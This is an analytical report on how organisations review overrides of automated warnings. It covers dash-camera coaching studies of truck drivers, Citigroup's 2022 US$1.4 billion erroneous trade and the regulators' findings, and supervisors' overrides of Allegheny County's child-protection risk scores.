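The evidence against the lights is also weaker than it may look. The confidence interval includes both a reduction of almost half in the odds of a serious clip and a 43 percent increase. In Group 1, 7.5 percent of clips were serious when drivers had only the lights, compared with 10.5 percent for both groups at the start, though the decline wasn't clearly larger than in the control group. NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, a summary for employers, therefore goes too far when it says that risky driving did not decline with feedback from the device alone.

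Seat belt use improved more. The share of clips with someone unbelted fell from 21.3 to 14.2 percent during coaching, while it rose from 31.2 to 40.1 percent in the control group (odds ratio 0.18, 95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.41). Both companies already required seat belts, so coaching probably worked partly by showing drivers that someone would now enforce the rule.

### After the coaching stopped

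Serious risky driving did not rebound when the programme ended. In the last period, which NIOSH says lasted about three months, 4.8 percent of clips from the formerly coached groups were serious, compared with 10.6 percent in the control group. By contrast, most of the benefit of the prompts in the antibiotic trial disappeared within a year.

Drivers may have formed better habits, which would fit correction. But the cameras were still recording, so drivers may also have expected somebody to watch the clips, in which case deterrence would have continued. A study could separate these explanations by removing the cameras from some vehicles and measuring driving another way. Three months is also a short follow-up, and the estimate is rough because the control group supplied only 1,287 clips in that period.

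For seat belts, the coached groups no longer had a significant advantage over the control group (odds ratio 0.57, 95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 2.00). The coached drivers had hardly relapsed, with someone unbelted in 14.9 percent of their clips. The gap narrowed because the control group's share fell from 40.1 to 25.3 percent, which the paper doesn't explain.

### What the comparison can't separate

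The control group had only five sites, which may explain its large swings. A new manager or a local seat-belt campaign at one site could have shifted the result. The analysis allowed for repeated clips from the same vehicle, but drivers at one site also share a supervisor and often the same roads, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals.

The experiment also had no group that received coaching without the lights. It shows what happened when supervisors added coaching to the lights, but coaching alone might have worked just as well.

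Coaching covered risky behaviour that the lights could not detect. The lights responded only to the vehicle's movements, so they did not warn drivers about using a phone or leaving a seat belt unfastened, although both counted as risky behaviour in the clips. Bell and colleagues suggest that the lights might prove more effective in an analysis of harsh manoeuvres alone. Part of coaching's advantage may therefore come from warning drivers about more kinds of behaviour rather than from a supervisor's involvement.

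Some dashboard cameras now sound an alert for risky behaviour. If a spoken "put down your phone" changes behaviour by itself, a supervisor's review would have less to add than it did in the NIOSH experiment. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) tested how often and how quickly a Nauto camera system gave alerts for six risky behaviours in a heavy truck. The sponsor chose the tasks, and the test did not measure whether drivers became safer.

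The vendor supplied the equipment, trained the supervisors and scored the clips, which gave it an interest in a good result. Bell and colleagues don't mention any step to keep the observers from knowing which sites had coaching. They also excluded 16 percent of the clips because a camera was blocked or out of position. If drivers who expected coaching covered the camera more often, the results would look better than they should.

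Of the 292 drivers who had at least one serious clip during the coaching periods, 258 (88 percent) had at least one coaching session. The figure was 80 percent or more at most sites but only 52 percent at one. *Evaluation of feedback to truck drivers to increase safe driving*, a set of preliminary slides by Bell, Wirth and colleagues, shows that this was one of the delivery company's sites. These percentages can overstate how fully supervisors coached, because a driver with serious clips in ten different weeks counted as coached after a single session. The results therefore reflect the coaching that busy supervisors actually gave, and fuller coaching might have worked better.

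### Earlier results without a control group

The best-known earlier study had no control group. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech followed drivers at two trucking companies for 17 weeks. They published the results in the FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) and again in a journal in 2011. For the first four weeks, cameras only recorded. For the next 13, drivers saw a warning light and managers could review the clips with them. The FMCSA paid for the study, and DriveCam, the vendor, collected and scored the data.

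Recorded safety events fell by about 37 percent at Carrier A, a long-haul company, and by 52 percent at Carrier B, which drove shorter routes. The control group in the NIOSH experiment also improved, so some of these reductions might have happened without the programme. The baseline was also short, with only 58 events at Carrier A and 65 at Carrier B over four weeks.

Carrier B had the larger reduction even though its managers mostly ignored the coaching instructions. Of the 14 drivers there who answered a questionnaire after a coaching session, only one had watched the video, and drivers rated the sessions moderately negative on average. Feedback was usually a message sent to all participating drivers through the dispatching device, such as a reminder to wear a seat belt. Hickman and Hanowski conclude that this was apparently enough to change how people drove.

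But drivers at Carrier B also blocked the cameras. Observers found 2 recordings with the driver's face camera blocked in the first four weeks and 276 in the next 13. The company officially counted only 117 safety events in those 13 weeks. Observers could still see the road in the blocked recordings, but could not tell whether the driver was on the phone, unbelted or asleep. Some of the 52 percent reduction may therefore be events that happened but that nobody could see.

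Other uncontrolled studies report even larger improvements. Bell and colleagues describe a pilot with 37 commercial vehicles in which incidents fell by 60 percent and the cost of crashes by 86 percent over three years, but it isn't clear from the pilot's report whether the vehicles had driven less. Hickman and Hanowski describe a study in which parents reviewed clips every week with their newly licensed teenagers, and events fell from 8.6 to 2.1 per 1,000 miles in 18 weeks. New drivers improve with practice anyway, so the reviews can't have caused all of that drop.

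### Prompt, in person and on video

Bell and colleagues tested a package, so their experiment can't show which features of the coaching mattered. Other studies give some hints.

Prompt feedback should help because a driver may not remember one hard stop among dozens. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports on a conference talk about a Virginia Tech study of 354 drivers in seven fleets. Coaching worked better when given within a week of the event, and sporadic coaching was less effective. The rate of serious events fell by 64 percent in one fleet and 37 percent in another during nine months of monitoring and coaching. It stayed low in the two months after the programme ended.

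But fleets that coach promptly may also be better managed in other ways, and the article doesn't mention randomly assigning fleets to fast or slow coaching. Hickman and Hanowski's results don't show a clear advantage for speed either. The average delay between an event and the coaching session was 5.8 days at Carrier A and 10.1 days at Carrier B, where events fell more. Carrier B had more events to begin with and many more blocked cameras, so this is weak evidence against prompt coaching. A one-week deadline is a sensible target, but nobody has shown that coaching after a week is too late.

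The video probably matters because it gives the driver and the supervisor the same facts to discuss. Video is also harder to fool than a simple sensor. Bell and colleagues mention an older study of ambulance crews in which drivers may have fooled a seat-belt sensor by fastening the belts behind their backs.

Carrier A provides some direct evidence on video. Events fell by 42 percent among the 13 drivers who watched a clip with a manager and by 34 percent among the 23 who did not. With so few drivers, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. Hickman and Hanowski emphasise that only the 42 percent reduction was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two reductions differed. Serious events fell by about three quarters among the drivers who watched a clip, but Carrier A recorded only 16 in the whole study.

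Talking face to face lets drivers explain themselves, which a message to the whole fleet does not, and this can matter because hard braking is sometimes the right decision. NIOSH advises employers that a driver who brakes harshly may have avoided a crash, and that a pattern of events is more informative than one event. A driver who expects blame for every hard stop might brake too gently when a child runs into the road. As with drug alerts, the reviewer has to distinguish justified actions from careless ones, and video of the seconds before the trigger makes this much easier.

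Supervisors in the NIOSH experiment had another advantage over hospital reviewers, because the vendor's observers had already screened the clips. In the random sample, 55 percent of usable clips showed no risky behaviour, and supervisors could skip clips like these. Most of the remaining clips were also easy to judge. Texting while driving, for example, is practically always wrong, whereas two expert reviewers may disagree about a risky drug combination. A hospital that copied the weekly meetings without the screening would probably benefit less from them.

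Supervisors can also reward or punish drivers. Bell and colleagues didn't know what consequences the two companies attached to safe or unsafe driving, so some of the effect may have come from fear of discipline rather than from the conversation.

A person outside the vehicle may still be necessary where warnings alone do little. In *The Effects of an In-vehicle Collision Warning System on Older Drivers' On-road Head Movements at Intersections*, a collision warning system did not reduce the number of warnings that older private drivers triggered. The researchers recommend some form of follow-up but did not test it.

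### Does coaching prevent crashes?

The NIOSH experiment can't show whether adding a supervisor's review changes collisions or claims. The vendor did not score collisions because of liability concerns, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The preliminary slides list motor liability and workers' compensation claims as outcomes the team planned to examine, but the published paper describes them as a subject for future research.

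Hickman and Hanowski recorded seven collisions at the two companies, three in the first four weeks and four in the next 13. The rate per mile was lower with the programme, but seven collisions are far too few to rule out chance.

Less texting and speeding would probably mean fewer crashes, and seat belts protect people in a crash. But a fall in risky clips can't be converted directly into a fall in crashes, because some of the behaviours that observers counted are much more dangerous than others.

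A published forecast seems to treat a fall in recorded events as a fall in crashes anyway. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) describes a Virginia Tech calculator that helps fleets decide whether to buy safety technology. According to the article, video monitoring will prevent between 20 and 52.2 percent of large-truck crashes that involve driver error, for $525 plus $40 a month. The upper figure is identical to the fall in recorded events at Carrier B. If it comes from there, the crash forecast is based on a before-and-after change in events at a company where drivers blocked the cameras.

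Published claims about actual crashes come mostly from companies and vendors. FreightWaves' *From event to improvement* cites a 2019 Virginia Tech study in which one group of carriers that used video coaching reported that their crash rates fell by an average of 49 percent. The article gives no figure for similar carriers without coaching. Companies may buy cameras after an unusually bad year, and their crashes would probably fall afterward anyway.

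*How driver coaching reduces collisions, according to AI dashcam data* (Fontana, 2026) discusses an analysis by Motive, a dashboard camera maker, of 1.2 billion hours of driving. Drowsy, distracted and aggressive driving consistently came before collisions, and near misses outnumbered collisions seven to one. This is a good reason to think coaching could prevent crashes, and a data set that large should contain enough crashes to test the idea. But the test would require comparing crash rates for similar drivers with and without coaching, ideally after randomly choosing who gets coached first.

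Research institutes can have commercial ties too. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the monitoring system for a federal test with 270 trucks came from Transecurity, a spin-off from the same Virginia Tech institute. A team under the institute's director founded the company. This is another reason to want a trial by researchers with no stake in the product, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

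### Drivers' objections to the cameras

Privacy was among the most common complaints from drivers in Hickman and Hanowski's study. Long-haul drivers sleep in their trucks, and the camera stayed active while they were off duty. Drivers could cover the camera while they slept, but it could still record sound if triggered. The researchers suggest recording only while the vehicle is in operation, which would address the complaint without losing any clips supervisors need.

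In *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, an interview study about fatigue among truck drivers, 33 participants discussed electronic monitors and work diaries, and none raised privacy concerns about using the devices. They valued practical help, such as a warning that a rest break was due. Their answers may not apply to a manager watching video of a driver's face, which is more intrusive than a reminder to rest.

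The way managers use the recordings seems to affect whether drivers accept them. At Carrier A, where managers mostly followed the coaching instructions, drivers rated the programme 7.4 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.9 at Carrier B. Only 22 drivers answered, and Hickman and Hanowski note that relations between drivers and managers also differed between the companies. They recommend that companies assess their safety culture before installing cameras, because drivers may see the programme as a way to blame them. Without that assessment, a company whose drivers already distrust their managers could end up with hundreds of blocked recordings and a misleadingly low count of safety events.

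## Citigroup, 2022: overridden trading warnings and how the bank monitored them

A trucking supervisor can usefully review a clip days later because the driver will be back on the road, but an overridden trading warning can cost a bank millions within minutes. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London dismissed a long list of warnings and accidentally sold US$1.4 billion of European shares. Less than two years earlier, the bank's own auditors had found that nobody checked whether some of its other traders were right to override such warnings.

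The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) covers the bank's trading controls from April 2018 to May 2022, while the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) focuses on the incident. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large financial firms, and the FCA supervises how firms behave in the markets. Both regulators wrote their notices to justify fines, so the notices focus on what went wrong. But Citigroup's London trading company did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA fines CGML £27,766,200 for failures in its trading systems and controls* (2024).

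### How US$58 million became US$444 billion

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells clients products that follow the price of shares or a share index. The desk trades the shares themselves so that the bank doesn't lose money when prices move. That morning, a public holiday in Britain, the bank received a large order for futures on a world share index. The trader planned to offset part of the risk by selling US$58 million of European shares.

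A tool for working out the contents of such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system. PTE had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. PTE created a basket of 349 share orders in 13 countries. Each unit was worth more than US$7,600, so the basket was worth US$444 billion.

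The trader did check the size, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price had failed, so PTE used minus 1 instead. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, and the trader expected 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

### One pop-up with 711 messages

At 08:56 PTE displayed a single pop-up with 711 warning messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five concerned hard stops, which the bank called "hard blocks", and the other 646 were soft alerts, or "soft blocks". The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and dismissed all the soft alerts with one click on the second option. PTE did not require the trader to scroll through them first.

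A trader who read even a few of the messages would probably have realised that something was badly wrong. According to the FCA, most of the soft alerts warned that an order for a single stock exceeded US$50 million or 30 percent of the stock's average daily trading. The average order in the intended basket would have been about US$166,000.

The most relevant soft alert, however, did not show the basket's total value. PTE was supposed to warn traders about any basket worth more than US$100 million, and this basket triggered the warning, but the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the total value of the basket). The PRA adds that the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this message. Missing market data had therefore undermined both the trader's own check and the warning meant to catch a mistaken total.

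The hard stops cancelled 58 of the orders, worth US$248 billion. There were 65 messages, presumably because a few orders exceeded two limits at once. PTE then displayed a second box, "Final Trade Confirmation", with the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The length of the list can't explain the second click, because the box displayed a total more than 3,000 times the intended value. The Bank of England described the trader as experienced. The trader may have confirmed by habit, having already checked the size once and seen the expected number. If so, another confirmation box would have done little good.

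The FCA's notice gives the fullest account of what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Share orders | Value (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| PTE creates the mistaken basket | 349 | 444 billion |
| PTE's hard stops cancel some orders | 58 | 248 billion |
| The rest go to the bank's automated trading system | 291 | 196 billion |
| That system rejects a few on arrival | 7 | 7 billion |
| It starts selling the others | 284 | 189 billion |
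| Automatic controls suspend most of these | 242 | 163 billion |
| Orders that nothing suspended | 42 | 24.6 billion |

The regulators' headline totals differ because they count orders at different stages. The PRA's US$196 billion is the value of the orders that reached the automated trading system. The FCA's news release gives US$189 billion because it excludes the seven orders that the system rejected on arrival, so it puts the value blocked by the bank's controls at US$255 billion instead of US$248 billion.

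By either count, automatic controls stopped most of the basket. Hard stops, rejections and suspensions held back about 94 percent of its value without anyone having to read a warning.

### Fourteen minutes of selling

The automated system began selling at about 08:56:40. It split each order into small portions to sell over the rest of the day, so other traders never saw anything close to US$189 billion on offer. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales, but the sales probably contributed, given the timing.

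At 09:07 the trader opened a report of the desk's market exposure to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The report should have shown a US$1.075 billion position that would gain from rising prices. Instead it showed a US$800 million position that would gain from falling prices and was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

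By then the bank had sold US$1.4 billion of shares, and the mistake cost it US$48 million. About 16 minutes had passed since the trader entered the order, and 14 since the selling began.

Banking Dive reports that Citigroup later called the incident "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". That is accurate, but the trader who had made the error identified it while checking something else. Two teams responsible for watching for such problems had not raised the alarm.

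### The alerts that other teams missed

The team that normally monitored orders from the bank's own traders was on scheduled leave. It had been short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it handed its duties to the electronic execution desk, which usually looked after client orders.

The monitoring screen displayed 284 information alerts between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46. Each concerned an order worth more than US$25 million, and the screen showed that all the orders came from one trader. The alerts did not block the orders, and nobody on the covering desk passed them on. As prices fell, the desk answered clients' questions, called trading desks within the bank and consulted news services to find out what was happening. It did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told it, after the trader had cancelled the order.

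The second team watched the whole bank for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. (These are the PRA's figures; the FCA agrees that eight alerts remained but is less consistent about which kind they were.) The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

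These alerts offered a better chance of limiting the damage than any later review of overrides, because they reached a second person while the bank was still selling. The bank sold an average of about US$100 million of shares a minute. If the selling was steady, a call to the trader within two minutes could have limited the total to roughly US$200 million. A call after five minutes would still have saved the bank money but would not have prevented the fall in prices.

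The electronic execution desk had missed an important alert before. In May 2018 an exchange rejected two matching orders, one to buy 3.5 million shares and one to sell them. The desk noticed the rejected purchase and sent part of it back to the exchange, but did not see the alert about the sale until after the auction had closed. The bank lost US$2.7 million. The monitoring screen had not linked the two orders or ranked alerts by value. The bank concluded that the screen should rank alerts by value, but the PRA doesn't say whether it did by 2022.

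An audit in November 2020 judged only 67 percent of the controls it reviewed in electronic execution to be effective, but the monitoring of alerts by trading staff was among the effective ones. Such a test may show that the usual people can respond to the usual number of alerts, but it is weaker evidence of what a covering desk will do on a public holiday when hundreds of alerts arrive in six seconds.

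### What the bank knew in 2020

On 3 August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported on share trading in the United States and Britain. They found that, for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, traders' overrides of soft alerts in two order systems, one of them PTE, were "not monitored for appropriateness". The alerts concerned an order's value, its price and its size relative to average daily trading. Two of these types also appeared in the 2022 pop-up.

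The auditors warned that mistaken orders could reach the market and "potentially cause market disruption". They judged 66 percent of the controls they tested to be effective. Managers had not included any of the problems in their own assessment of the controls.

On 28 October 2020 the compliance department also reported that managers of cash equities (ordinary share trading) did not monitor overrides of soft alerts. The PRA's summaries of the two reports list the same three problems in almost the same words, so the compliance staff may have been repeating the auditors' findings rather than confirming them independently.

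An incident in November 2020 suggests how traders treated the pop-up. A Delta One trader hedging a client's US$12.5 million sale received a warning that some orders would go out with a price limit, closed it and carried on. The warning was correct, because a software update had mistakenly applied limits meant for clients' orders to the bank's own trades. The trader realised something was wrong only when the orders took unusually long to complete.

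The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. This looks like alert fatigue, but it is one person's account, and the PRA gives no figures for how often traders saw or dismissed the pop-up. The bank suffered a minor loss and promptly removed the mistaken limits. But in 2022 the pop-up still let traders dismiss every soft alert at once, and the FCA criticised the bank for failing to review the pop-up's design.

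The bank also failed to notice changes to the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed a value limit in a separate price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval from a risk committee, which they did not know they needed. A trader who raises a limit, like a nurse who bypasses an infusion pump's drug library, can leave nothing in the override log. However, only 31 of the changes raised the limit, and the regulators don't suggest that any of them contributed to the 2022 error.

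In another case, in January 2021, the bank's staff switched off some duplicate checks in the software that routes orders to exchanges, and a bug also switched off a necessary one. Four months later, the software generated more than a million orders for one stock in about half an hour. The exchange noticed before the bank did, because the disabled check could not trigger an alert. Reviewing every override from those four months would not have revealed the fault.

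### Would reviewing overrides have prevented the loss?

The 2020 audit finding resembles the 2022 error closely, but it doesn't show that reviewing overrides would have prevented it.

The finding about overrides concerned cash equities managers, but the error happened on the Delta One desk. Both areas used PTE, so Delta One's overrides may also have gone unreviewed, though neither regulator says so. Compliance staff and auditors examined Delta One separately in October and November 2020. They reported weak detection of unusual activity and heavy reliance on manual work, and the auditors judged only 61 percent of the controls they tested to be effective. The PRA's summaries of those reports don't mention overrides.

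The bank may also have fixed the problem in cash equities before May 2022. According to the PRA, the bank had dealt with a significant majority of the issues from the audit and compliance reports by then, but the notice doesn't list which ones.

The finding looks more predictive in hindsight than it was. The PRA's notice collects four years of criticism of the bank's controls, and with so many findings, at least one was likely to resemble whatever went wrong. Other firms had similar weaknesses. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to firms across the market about slow progress on trading controls and stressed the importance of automatic hard and soft limits on large trades. Judging how well unmonitored overrides predict accidents would require knowing how many of those firms had the same problem but no accident.

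Timing is an even bigger obstacle, because a manager who read the override log that evening would have found the mistake hours after the trader had cancelled the order.

The regulators blame the loss mainly on the London desk's lack of a hard stop on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used one since May 2013. In 2022 its limit was US$4 billion, and the mistaken basket was 111 times as large. Neither regulator lists the failure to monitor overrides among the bank's breaches, although both criticise how easily traders could dismiss the pop-up.

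The regulators are probably right that this hard stop would have worked, but they don't explain how it would have handled a basket whose value could not be calculated. The equivalent soft alert in London could not calculate the value that morning but still fired, so a hard stop built the same way would presumably have cancelled the basket. If the software had treated the missing value as zero, however, the basket could have gone through. According to the FCA, a different hard stop, on orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading, would have cancelled every order in the basket. The bank already applied this limit to orders that went to exchanges without passing through its trading algorithms.

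A hard stop can also block legitimate actions, as happened in the warfarin trial. But a US$4 billion limit is about 69 times the value of the basket the trader intended, so it would probably block few genuine orders.

Reviewing overrides before the accident could still have led the bank to fix the pop-up. A reviewer who examined a few months of records might have seen that traders dismissed long lists of messages within seconds, or that warnings often lacked market data. The bank could then have displayed the basket's total value first, separated the hard stops from the soft alerts, or rejected any basket whose value it could not calculate.

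For this to work, the log would have to record how many times traders clicked through the pop-up, how many messages they dismissed, and how long the pop-up was open. The trader's single click on 2 May could count as one override or as 646. A monthly report that counted only messages would mostly reflect a few large baskets, while one that counted only clicks wouldn't show how many messages the trader had dismissed each time.

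Even with such evidence, the bank might have left the pop-up unchanged, as the hospital committees in Boston did with their alerts. It already had a trader's account of frequent pop-ups from the November 2020 incident, but it did not revise the design.

Sign-off could have stopped the order in time if a second person had to approve the override before the order left PTE. The bank had used a similar rule after the 2018 incident, when it decided that traders would need a senior desk head's approval for orders with no price limit. A colleague who hadn't just typed the order would have had a good chance of questioning "US$196 billion". But people who had to approve every pop-up would be prone to approval fatigue, so the bank would have needed to reserve sign-off for very large baskets. Nobody has tested this, and a hard stop is simpler for baskets above US$4 billion.

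### Fines and repairs

In May 2024 the PRA fined the London company £33.88 million and the FCA fined it £27.77 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The 11KBW (2024) announcement, from the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the PRA's fine as the regulator's first under its algorithmic trading rules.

The FCA's penalty calculation reflects the weight it gave to the missing hard stop. It set the initial penalty at 15 percent of the revenue that the Delta One desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced the limit. The PRA started from 25 percent of the revenue that Delta One earned in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2021.

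The German regulator BaFin (2024) fined Citigroup's German subsidiary €12.975 million. According to Banking Dive, the subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to a London unit of the bank but remained responsible for it. The Helsinki stock exchange also reprimanded the subsidiary and fined it €350,000 (Finextra, *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*).

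The bank changed its main limits within two weeks of the error:

| Control | On 2 May 2022 | New setting | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop on the value of one order | US$2 billion | US$250 million | 5 May |
| Suspension of sales after a price movement | 15% | 5% | 6 May |
| Hard stop on the value of a whole basket | None | US$4 billion | 13 May |
| Hard stop on an order's size relative to average daily trading | None for orders sent to the trading algorithms | 95% | 13 May |

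(The dates are the FCA's. The PRA dates the second change to 5 May.)

The limit on price movements was originally 5 percent. The electronic execution desk raised it to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. On 2 May 2022 the limit suspended only eight orders. Both regulators conclude that the bank would have sold less if the limit had still been 5 percent.

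In July 2022 the PRA required the company to have an outside expert review its controls. The reviewer found that the bank had taken positive steps to prevent a similar incident but had tested its trading systems only one at a time. The PRA points out that the bank had therefore never tested what would happen in its other systems after a trader wrongly overrode a soft alert in PTE.

The fixes the regulators list are mostly new or stricter limits. They don't report in either notice that the bank has redesigned the pop-up or that anyone now reviews overrides, though both may have happened.

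When the PRA published its notice, the bank still had some of the older audit and compliance issues to resolve and intended to finish before the end of 2025. Citigroup Global Markets Limited's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 names an improved control environment as a priority and refers to the "timely completion of remediation", but that wording is too general to show how much of the work on trading controls was complete. Neither the bank nor the PRA appears to have publicly confirmed that it met the deadline.

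## Child-protection hotlines: overrides that need a supervisor's approval

Nobody has tested whether requiring a second person's approval would stop mistaken trades, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has years of records from a similar rule at its child-protection hotline. Staff there use software that estimates the risk to a child, and only a supervisor can decide not to investigate a family with one of the highest scores. In Kentucky, judges who depart from the bail default for lower-risk defendants have to give a reason but don't need anyone's approval.

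### From a phone call to a risk score

State law requires the county to investigate some reports, including those of physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the others, which concern risks such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

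A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the first version, which used more than 100 facts about each child from sources such as child-welfare, jail and mental health records. One statistical model estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and a second estimated the chance of another report within two years if it did not. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the referral.

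A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered the label "mandatory screen-in" (screening in a referral means investigating it). Despite the name, a supervisor could override the label by writing a justification. The county says it documents and reviews these overrides.

The second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped the model that predicted further reports. It also added a default in the other direction, so that supervisors now have to override the software to investigate some low-scoring families. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives more recent thresholds:

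| Rules in force | Investigate by default | Don't investigate by default |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Foster-care score of 18 or more | No such default |
| From November 2018 | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Score of 10 or less and every child at least 12 |
| April 2024 | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less and every child at least 7 |

Widening the low-risk default matters for override review because, if that default discourages a sound override, an eight-year-old in danger may get no visit. When the high-risk default discourages one, a family goes through an unnecessary investigation.

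Supervisors also make the final decision on every call, labelled or not, so requiring their approval adds less than it seems to. The label changes the decision they start from and requires them to write something down, but it doesn't bring in a second person, as requiring a second nurse's signature does. Comparing labelled with unlabelled calls therefore shows little about the value of a second opinion.

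### How often supervisors overrode the default

Between December 2016 and November 2018, the county investigated 61 percent of the calls labelled mandatory, so supervisors overrode the label for the other 39 percent. The county investigated 47 percent of other high-scoring calls and 31 percent of low-scoring calls.

Researchers have published lower override rates. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff did not investigate 34 percent of labelled cases up to December 2017. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) put the figure at 21 percent of labelled children. The 21 percent figure is probably too low, because the county later told the researchers that their data contained errors, and in the corrected data staff investigated a much smaller share of children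 overall.

The county doesn't consider all these overrides sound. It explains that many of the children were older and the allegations didn't feel like abuse or neglect to the screening staff. But hospital records suggest that high-scoring children are at risk. Among children with the top foster-care score, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with the lowest score.

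Some of those overrides may still have been right. A teenager who may harm herself needs help, but an investigation of her parents may not be the right kind, and the county has considered steering such children towards other services. The first version of the tool was also far from precise. Given one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, it would have ranked the first child higher about 70 percent of the time. The county's figures measure how often supervisors disagreed with the software, but not whether they were right to do so.

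The records also leave out decisions that staff made before running the tool. In late 2017, short-staffed screeners began sorting calls into piles by how serious they seemed. Some families in the "not serious" pile had high scores when staff ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. Nobody had overridden anything, so a review of overrides would not have found the problem. The county says it was lucky to notice, and it now monitors how long calls wait for a score.

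### When the software displayed the wrong score

A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study whether staff followed mistaken scores. For more than a year after the launch, some database queries, such as those for a family's past contact with child welfare, wrongly returned zero. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and staff's decisions in 11,802 referrals.

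Screeners often corrected for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred for investigation almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigators, who never see the score, offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had picked out families with real needs.

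Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the top bracket. When the software wrongly applied the mandatory label, supervisors overrode it 43 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for all labelled cases. The need for approval didn't stop staff from correcting errors, but the county still investigated 57 percent of the wrongly labelled cases. A wrong label here means only that the software miscalculated the score, not necessarily that the child was safe. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a case that should have scored 17 is still risky.

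The fault also removed the label from some cases that should have had it. Supervisors could close these cases without an override, but the county investigated them about as often as correctly labelled cases, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of the approval requirement, and it suggests that the requirement added little. The county similarly wrote in 2019 that its defaults had led to "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

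However, the fault didn't affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts the score most for families with long histories, which staff could still see in the county's records. Staff may have been especially ready to investigate those families, which would hide any effect of the missing label.

There is also some evidence that the label mattered. The share of qualifying cases that were investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the launch, with a sharp increase in the first month. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the tool because they saw no other change in policy at the time. But according to the county's evaluation summary, two other things changed when the tool was introduced. The county revised its rules on which families get a preliminary home visit, and screeners began recommending a decision to the supervisor instead of only gathering information.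 The increase could come from these changes, the score, the default or the written justification, and the study can't separate their effects.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. People hired since then may be less able to tell when a score is wrong.

### Racial gaps with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made while using the software with those the software would have made alone, assuming it would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. In their data, the software alone would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

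After the county supplied corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, report the new figures. The last row comes from their count of children with the mandatory label:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
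|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Software alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Software alone, labelled children only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding holds up well. In the corrected data, a cut-off of 15 would have led to many more investigations than staff opened, which could inflate the gap. But the gap would also have been larger than the staff's if the software had selected only the much smaller group of labelled children for investigation.

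In the first two rows, staff reduced the racial gap compared with a policy that the county never used, but the gap hardly changed from what it was under their own decisions before the tool.

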